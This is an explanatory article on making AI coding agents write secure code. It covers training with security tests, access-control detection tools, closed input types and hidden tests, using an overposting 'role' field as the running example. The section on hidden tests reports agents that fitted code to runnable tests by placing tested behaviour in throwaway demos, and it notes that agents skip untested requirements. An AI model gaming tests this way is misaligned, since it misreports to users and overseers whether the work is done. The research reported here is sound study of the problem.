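Repair loops use tests each time a model writes a program. Training uses them beforehand, so that the model may write safer code even when no attack tests are available. Wang and colleagues developed SecureVibe for this purpose after finding that the less secure of two agents seldom planned or tested for the hidden risk. They first trained Qwen 3.5 35B on 1,648 examples:

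| Task in the example | Examples |
|---|---|
| Write a feature without being told the weakness | 505 |
| Write a feature with the likely weakness named | 938 |
| Write a security test for a known weakness | 110 |
| Identify the likely weakness from a feature description | 95 |

A larger model, MiniMax M2.7, produced the examples, and the researchers kept only successful ones. A security test had to distinguish the vulnerable code from the fixed code.

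For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen on 1,670 coding examples with no planning or test writing. They then continued training the first copy in two alternative ways, one using rewards and the other using hints. PatchEval-Gen asks for features in existing projects, while AutoBaxBench asks for new backends:

| Training | PatchEval-Gen: works | Works and is secure | AutoBaxBench: works | Works and is secure |
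|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| Coding examples only | 54.7% | 10.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% |
| Coding, planning and testing examples | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| The same, then rewards | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| The same, then hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

On AutoBaxBench, 55% of the untrained model's working programs were secure. Training on coding examples alone left that share unchanged, but adding planning and testing examples raised it to 68%. This is good evidence that the added examples improved security as well as functionality. However, the researchers added both kinds together, so it is unclear how much the 110 test-writing examples contributed. On PatchEval-Gen, neither set of examples improved the combined score.

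The scores in the last two rows may partly reflect practice on the test tasks. The paper's appendix assigns 100 PatchEval-Gen tasks and 420 AutoBaxBench tasks to the later training, the same numbers of tasks as in the two test sets.

### Rewards and hints

In the reward version, the model attempts each task several times and receives a score for each attempt. Here is how the scores would apply to the profile page, assuming that a security test sends `role`:

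| Result | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | −1 | The agent stops without submitting code |
| Patch can't be applied | −0.75 | The patch doesn't match the project's files |
| Functional tests fail | −0.5 | The handler refuses every update |
| Only functional tests pass | 0.5 | The handler saves every field |
| Both kinds of test pass | 1 | The handler uses a correct allowlist |

A program that fails its functional tests gets −0.5 even if every attack fails, so the model can't earn a good score by blocking everyone.

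Training depends on how each attempt's reward compares with the others for the same task. Suppose three of four attempts are vulnerable because they save every field, and each earns 0.5, while the fourth uses an allowlist and earns 1. The average reward is 0.625, so training makes the allowlist more likely and the vulnerable handler less likely, even though the vulnerable handler earned a positive reward.

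If all four attempts save every field, they earn the same reward, so SecureVibe has nothing to compare and discards the group. It also discards the group if no security test sends `role`, though all four vulnerable handlers then earn 1. The model can't learn from rewards to protect a field unless a test detects when the field is unprotected.

Hints about the vulnerability help when the model rarely succeeds by itself. The same model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher gets the hint. Training makes the student's word-by-word predictions more like the teacher's. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the hints using the security tests, so the tests still supplied much of the information.

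Giving the model the attack input and the safe result improved the security of its code more than naming the class of weakness, which barely helped. For the profile page, "send `role` set to `admin` and check that it stays `member`" would therefore be a more useful hint than "avoid CWE-915".

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

BaxBench and SusVibes provide a cleaner test because SecureVibe didn't train on either. The best version for each measure raised the combined score on BaxBench by 6.9 percentage points and the functional score on SusVibes by 13.6. Wang and colleagues also reported results for tasks with weakness classes that were absent from the training data:

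| Training | SusVibes: works | Works and is secure | BaxBench: works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 7.7% | 31.4% | 10.7% |
| Examples | 30.8% | 12.8% | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Examples, then rewards | 33.3% | 15.4% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Examples, then hints | 38.5% | 19.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |

On SusVibes, the version with hints succeeded on 15 of 78 tasks, up from six, a gain of 11.5 percentage points in the combined score. Half of its working programs were secure, up from 38% before training. On BaxBench, the same version wrote more working programs, but the share of them that were secure stayed at about 34%. Rewards raised that share to 45%. Some of the improvement therefore came from safer code and some from better programming in general. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary software problems, also rose from 60.9% to as much as 65.0%.

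A class of weakness that is missing from the training data can still resemble one that is included. For example, the training data contained no tasks labelled as unsafe file uploads, but it did contain path traversal, which the researchers consider similar. The results suggest that training can help with related weaknesses, but they don't show that a model would learn to protect `role` without any examples of forbidden fields.

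The hints also slightly reduced functionality, by 2.0 percentage points on PatchEval-Gen and 0.9 on AutoBaxBench, compared with training only on examples. The researchers think the model trained with hints sometimes focused too much on security. It still wrote more working code than the original model.

### Training with AuraForge's tests

AuraForge's tests wrongly rejected far fewer safe programs than developers' tests did, so they might also be better for training. Wang and colleagues used both kinds of test to select training examples for a small model, Qwen 3.5 4B. A larger model attempted the tasks, and the small model learned from the attempts that passed both the functional and the security tests. The test results were not used as rewards during training.

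| Tests used to select examples | SusVibes: works | Works and is secure | JavaScript and TypeScript tasks: works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Developers' tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| AuraForge's tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, AuraForge's tests raised the functional score by 19.7 percentage points and the combined score by 6.2. Developers' tests raised them by 14.9 and 4.4. The difference in security amounts to only four tasks. With AuraForge's tests, the model wrote working and secure code for 11 of the 186 SusVibes tasks and 7 of the 82 tasks in the other benchmark. With developers' tests, it did so for 9 and 5.

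Even that difference may come from more tasks rather than better tests. AuraForge can write tests for vulnerabilities where the developers wrote none, so its training set drew on 679 tasks, compared with 347 for the developers' tests. A fair comparison would use both kinds of test to select examples from the same attempts at the same 347 tasks.

On SusVibes, the advantage came from writing more working code. About 21% of the working programs were secure after training with AuraForge's tests, compared with 22% after training with developers' tests. On the JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, the shares were 23% and 19%, respectively. These figures combine many kinds of weakness, so they can't show whether either model became less likely to save a client's `role` field.

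## Where the rule about a field can come from when no test states it

Attack tests, repair loops and training rewards can protect `role` only after somebody decides that members may not set it. A functional suite doesn't contain that decision. It is a partial specification, so many programs satisfy it, including the vulnerable profile handler, which the team would reject if asked.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 303 repair tasks built around requirements that reviewers raised in real code reviews. Each task has a functional test, a separate test for the requirement, and two prepared patches. One patch passes both tests. The other passes only the functional test, which shows that the functional test does not enforce the requirement. In one task, a function that exports a data table has to raise an error for an unsupported type of number, and the reviewer required the error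 message to name the type. Agents using four models received both the bug report and the requirement. Of their 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) violated the requirement.

Those agents had the rule in writing, but nobody has written one for the profile page. *TestJack* (2026), a study of gaps in coding benchmarks, calls a requirement explicit if a clause of the task states it and implicit otherwise. Some implicit requirements are clear to any careful reader. But a program also contains behaviour that its author happened to write, and a reader can't know whether that behaviour is required. Almost everyone would agree that members shouldn't promote themselves, so the rule about `role` is clear even though it is implicit, but the rules for many other fields are unclear.

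### Field names

Suppose the `users` table gains two columns. `plan` holds "free" or "team", and `manager_id` holds the ID of the user's manager. Whether members may set them depends on the business:

| Field | Members may set it if | Members may not set it if |
|---|---|---|
| `plan` | The company sends a bill each month for whichever plan the account used | The payment code sets it after a card payment succeeds |
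| `manager_id` | It only places people on an organisation chart | The manager approves the user's expenses |

If managers approve expenses, a member could name a friend as their manager and have the friend approve anything.

A field's name is the easiest clue. A person or a model can guess that `role`, `is_admin` and `credit_balance` need protection, but can't tell from the names alone whether `plan` and `manager_id` do. If a cautious tester treated both as protected, the tests would fail on a correct application that lets members switch plans, and a developer who sees enough false alarms may delete the tests.

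A field with a harmless-sounding name can also need protection. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a commerce platform where staff with permission to manage customers could change any user's email address. These staff could put their own address on an administrator's account and then reset the password. In the profile example, users may edit `email`, but only in their own row.

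### Schemas and database constraints

RestTestGen's comparison of returned and accepted fields would probably miss both columns, for the same reason it can miss `role`. An application that sells plans probably has a checkout operation that accepts `plan`, and a personnel page probably accepts `manager_id`.

Database constraints restrict which values a field can hold, but not who can set them. A constraint can limit `plan` to "free" and "team", and a foreign key can require `manager_id` to match an existing user's ID. Both would still allow a member to upgrade their own plan or choose a friend as their manager.

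Foreign keys hold some information about access. In *BACGUARD*, Ndebugre (2026) built a proxy, a program between the client and the application, that reads the database to work out who owns each record. If a book's `user_id` points to Alice, the proxy can block another user's request for that book even if the application doesn't check who owns it. But ownership isn't always the whole rule, and in artificial cases with shared records, an owner-only rule blocked three of five legitimate requests. The proxy therefore also reads the tables that record sharing, and leaves the decision to the application or a reviewer when the relationships are unclear.

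The `manager_id` key, which links an employee's row to a manager's row, could mean that the manager may edit the employee's record, may only read it, or has no rights over it. None of these meanings determines whether the employee may change the key.

BACGuard also checks for privileged fields, and it stopped a mass assignment attack on VAmPI, the vulnerable library API described earlier. The protected field there is called `admin`, so the result doesn't show how the check would treat an ambiguous name.

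### Neighbouring handlers

Other handlers that write the same column may contain the missing rule. If the checkout handler changes `plan` only after a payment, and the administrator's page changes it only after a permission check, a profile handler that changes it without either is probably wrong. But for `manager_id`, the only other code that writes the column may be a nightly import from the personnel system, which has no user and so no permission check to compare against.

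FLINT, Yang and colleagues' tool for finding broken access control, compares neighbouring handlers. If at least two handlers have a stricter check than a third for the same type of record, FLINT prompts a model to judge whether the third needs that check too. This exposed a flaw in a plugin for Mattermost, a team messaging program. Users had to own a comment to delete or edit it, but anyone could restore a deleted one.

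The comparison is less useful when neighbouring handlers share the flaw, because an unprotected handler then looks normal. Yang and colleagues also ran FLINT on 227 handlers from the same files as known vulnerabilities. They read the 37 handlers that FLINT ranked as its most certain findings, and 24 repeated the known flaw in their file. Of the 41 known vulnerabilities in this experiment, the comparison found only one that FLINT's other checks had missed.

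### Written policy

A team may have described its rules in documentation or code comments. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can combine such descriptions into an access policy. In one example, a bookshop's documentation allows publishers to view their own books, the code shows that a book's `owner` field identifies its publisher, and a comment gives one publisher access to a book belonging to someone else. A model that reads only one of these will get the policy wrong.

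They varied the evidence for 12 projects that use Cedar, a language for access rules, and ran 442 test requests against the resulting policies:

| Evidence, in addition to the project's schema | Requests decided as expected |
|---|---|
| Code, comments and documentation | 91.9% |
| Comments and documentation | 58.4% |
| Code and documentation | 55.9% |
| Code and comments | 47.7% |
| Code only | 63.8% |
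| Documentation only | 57.9% |
| Comments only | 52.0% |

The benefit of combining all three is probably smaller than it appears in the table. A model wrote the test requests from the full evidence, and only the policies in the first row were based on that same evidence. Code alone also did better than code with comments, which suggests that some of the differences are noise.

Their method also has a problem when the application is vulnerable: if the sources conflict, it instructs the model to prioritize what the code does. If the documentation reserved `plan` for the payment system but the profile handler saved every field, the resulting policy could allow members to set `plan`.

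A model can also drop the conditions from a clear written rule when it turns the rule into code. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), models working directly from policy text left out the condition in 60% of rules that depended on ownership and 44% of those that depended on a record's status. For example, a model could turn "Managers may change `manager_id` for their own team" into "managers may change `manager_id`".

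Sometimes the only record of a rule is that a form leaves a field out. If an old profile form had no control for `plan`, that may have been the only sign that members couldn't set it. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved an old application to new code. The agent kept rules that the old code enforced through explicit validation, but it lost others that depended on optional parameters, settings or conditions in a form.

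### Asking someone who knows

An agent could find out whether members may set `manager_id` by asking the user, "May members change their own manager?" It has to ask about the specific field, because a person asked only "Should this page be secure?" may not know that the column exists. To do this, the agent has to list the columns, find the doubtful ones and explain what could happen if a member set them.

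The right person to ask can be hard to identify. Someone in charge of the profile page may say that members can choose their manager, without knowing that the expenses system relies on the same column. The agent may also have little reason to ask, because rewards based on tests would give no credit for a question about `manager_id`. *TestJack* suggests that agents sometimes recognise an implicit requirement and skip it, because such rewards give no credit for untested behaviour.

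### Why a missing check is hard to find

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty by comparing a missing permission check with SQL injection. In an injection, text from a request reaches a database command in a form that can change the command. This is dangerous in any application, so a tool can trace the text's path using a rule written once for the programming language.

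A handler that returns any invoice to any logged-in user is correct if invoices are shared documents, and wrong if each belongs to one account. A tool therefore has to determine which the developers intended. It can detect a dangerous data flow by following one path, but to establish that a check is missing it has to examine the whole application, because code outside the handler may already restrict users to their own invoices.

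To catch overposting, a scanner can flag a handler that saves the whole request body, whatever the columns mean. But once the handler has an allowlist, the code doesn't show whether `manager_id` should be on it.

### ABSENTIA and BAC-Bench

ABSENTIA directs a language model through an application's source code in three steps:

1. Agents list the application's routes, each a web address with an HTTP method, and record the code, permission checks and database operations behind each one.
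2. For every route, an agent writes down the properties that the route should guarantee. One might be that only the account that owns an invoice can read it.
3. The agent looks for the code that enforces each property and tries to describe a request that would break it. If it can, it reports a flaw.

Duarte and colleagues tested ABSENTIA on 30 published vulnerabilities in 25 open-source applications. They call this collection BAC-Bench, but it isn't the repair benchmark of the same name from Liu and colleagues. Two conventional scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of the 30. The table compares three ways of using the same model, MiniMax-2.5:

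| Method | Vulnerabilities found | Average reports per vulnerability tested | Reports that another model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches freely | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| Agents read every route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| ABSENTIA | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

Most of the gain came from reading every route. The applications had a median of 220 routes, and the agent that searched freely used an average of only 59 of its 200 permitted turns. Writing down the properties cut the number of reports by a third, but it isn't clear that the remaining reports were more accurate. A security reviewer who checked a smaller sample confirmed 42% of the reports from ABSENTIA and 43% of those from the version without that step.

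A useful tool should also stop reporting a flaw once developers have fixed it. ABSENTIA did so for 17 of the 19 vulnerabilities it found. Of the 11 vulnerabilities it missed, eight were on routes it had read, so the agent had the relevant code but didn't detect the flaw. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, found 22 of the 27 vulnerabilities whose routes ABSENTIA had listed, while MiniMax-2.5 found 19.

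Overposting is not the main weakness in any of the 30. Half mainly involve access to another user's record, and a third are operations with no permission check. Models can therefore often infer that an invoice belongs to an account, but these results don't show whether they can infer who should be allowed to set `manager_id`.

### Letting a model propose and a verifier decide

FLINT is neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines a language model with conventional program analysis. For each handler, the model lists the stored records that the request selects and the lines of code that restrict access to them. A separate verifier then traces where the values in those lines come from. Only the verifier can dismiss a possible problem that the model flags.

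One flaw it found shows why this helps. In a business intelligence platform, a function for deleting access tokens used a permission library to check whether the caller could delete a certain user's token. But the function filled in the caller's own ID as the owner instead of reading the owner from the stored token, so the check approved everyone. When Yang and colleagues asked the model whether the code restricted deletion, it pointed to this check, but the verifier rejected the check because none of its values came from the stored token.

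FLINT found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 of 57 popular applications, and the researchers confirmed each with a working attack. They also compared it with other methods on 69 handlers, each in a vulnerable and a fixed version. All four methods below used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the figures are averages across projects:

| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
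|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads selected code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |

The two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, told more pairs apart than FLINT did, although Claude Code cost four to five times as much to run. In the ABSENTIA experiment, however, an undirected agent found only three vulnerabilities. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues pointed their agents at a particular handler, while the ABSENTIA agent had to search a whole application. Agents seem much better at judging a handler than at deciding which handlers to read.

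FLINT checks access to records that the client selects, so it isn't designed to find most overposting. The vulnerable profile handler, for example, uses the login session to select row 42. FLINT does report a handler that takes a record's new owner from the request, as GitHub's handler for public keys apparently did, but the model first has to detect that the handler writes that field. One of the cases FLINT missed was a reference written by mass assignment, where the code may never name the field.

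### Putting the rule in the code

Instead of inferring which fields need protection, a team can require every handler to declare the fields it accepts. In Pydantic, it can give each kind of caller a separate input type:

```python
class MemberProfileUpdate(BaseModel, extra="forbid"):
    display_name: str | None = None
    bio: str | None = None
    email: str | None = None

class AdminAccountUpdate(MemberProfileUpdate):
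    role: str | None = None
```

Both types are closed, so they reject any field that they don't declare. One generic test can then check every operation that accepts JSON:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("route", json_write_routes(app))
def test_undeclared_field_is_refused(route):
    reset_database()
    body = valid_body(route)
    extra = send(route, {**body, "no_such_field": 1})
    assert 400 <= extra.status_code < 500
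    control = send(route, body)
    assert 200 <= control.status_code < 300
```

`json_write_routes` lists the operations, `valid_body` builds an ordinary request for each, and `send` logs in as a suitable user. The final request is the control. Whoever writes this test doesn't need to know about `role`, `plan` or `manager_id`, because a closed type handles all undeclared names the same way. The test covers new routes automatically, but it checks only the top level of each body, so nested objects need the same check.

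Refusing undeclared fields matters most for ambiguous fields. If members should be able to choose their manager but nobody has declared `manager_id`, the feature won't work and someone will complain. That mistake is much easier to discover than a security flaw, so a closed type is a better starting point than tests for individual fields.

### How explicit rules go wrong

The main objection is that developers also have to maintain these declarations. A closed type stops requests from setting a new table column, but a developer may add the column to `MemberProfileUpdate` just to get its value onto the profile page. The generic test still passes, because the field is now declared.

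The shared handler described earlier can cause the same problem if it accepts `AdminAccountUpdate` from everyone. An extra-field test in which an ordinary member sends `role` would catch this, so a team still needs such tests for the fields it knows are sensitive.

A rule can also become outdated without any change to the table or the handler. Suppose members may set `manager_id` because it affects only the organisation chart. Another team later builds an expenses system that lets managers approve claims. The field now needs protection, but every existing test still passes. Explicit types help a little, because a developer working on expenses can search the code for `manager_id` and find each type that accepts it. The same search would miss a handler that saves every field.

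Some evidence suggests that developers neglect written rules. Mostofa and colleagues checked developer-written access policies in 228 projects. Depending on the policy language, 40.6% to 55.7% failed that language's own validation tool. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the policy granted the wrong access. In a popular monitoring platform, four policy files failed only because a configuration file was missing. Even so, a policy that the tools can't load is a poor source of rules.

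### Hidden tests

Another partial answer is to hide some tests from the agent that writes the code, because agents can adapt too closely to tests they can run. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked agents to build a software library. When the agents could run the tests, they put the tested behaviour in a throwaway demonstration and either left the library unused or didn't build it. Without access to the tests, they built too little of the library.

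An agent's own tests aren't a good substitute. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to projects in stages, and they finished 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on the agent's own tests was weak evidence that a stage would pass the hidden ones.

For *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used agents to create 353 software projects with planted vulnerabilities. The agent under evaluation can run public functional tests, which the vulnerable project already passes. It has to find and repair the vulnerabilities without being told where they are or seeing the attacks. Hidden tests then check the project's functions and attempt the attacks. Luo and colleagues tried nine models in two agent frameworks, and the best combination fully repaired 28.33% of the projects. The tested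 agents knew they were looking for vulnerabilities, so the low score isn't simply due to instructions that left out security.

Hiding a test prevents an agent from writing code to fit it, but somebody still has to think of the rule it checks. SecProbe's attacks target the vulnerabilities its own agents planted. An expert reviewed 100 patches that had passed the tests and found eight incomplete.

Hidden tests can also be unfair when a field is ambiguous. A hidden test can reasonably check that members can't set `role`, even if the task never mentions that rule. Checking that they can't set `plan` would penalise an agent for assuming a different billing system. *TestJack* rejects tests of behaviour that the task doesn't require, and other benchmark designers have the same reason to leave `plan` out. Hidden tests are therefore best suited to rules that nearly everyone would accept, and are least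 helpful for fields like `plan`, where the agent most needs information about the business.

### Privacy and deletion

Rules about deletion have the same structure. A functional test might delete an account and confirm that the user can no longer log in. The user's messages could still be in a search index or an analytics database. Testing for this requires a list of every place that holds a copy, and the list becomes incomplete when a developer adds another.

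Meta has used past privacy mistakes as a source of rules. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH that starts with a description of a concern, such as an earlier privacy fault. A model adds a similar fault to a copy of existing code. If the existing tests still pass, and a further check suggests that the fault changes the program's behaviour, the model writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

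Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes from its Android apps and obtained 571 new tests. Of these, 277 didn't cover any new lines, so a tool that kept only tests that add coverage would have discarded them. In trials, engineers from WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely about privacy. They often accepted the others for covering unusual cases or untested code.

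The same method could protect the profile page after an incident, but only once developers have fixed the handler, because ACH, like the test generator described earlier, keeps only tests that pass on the current code.
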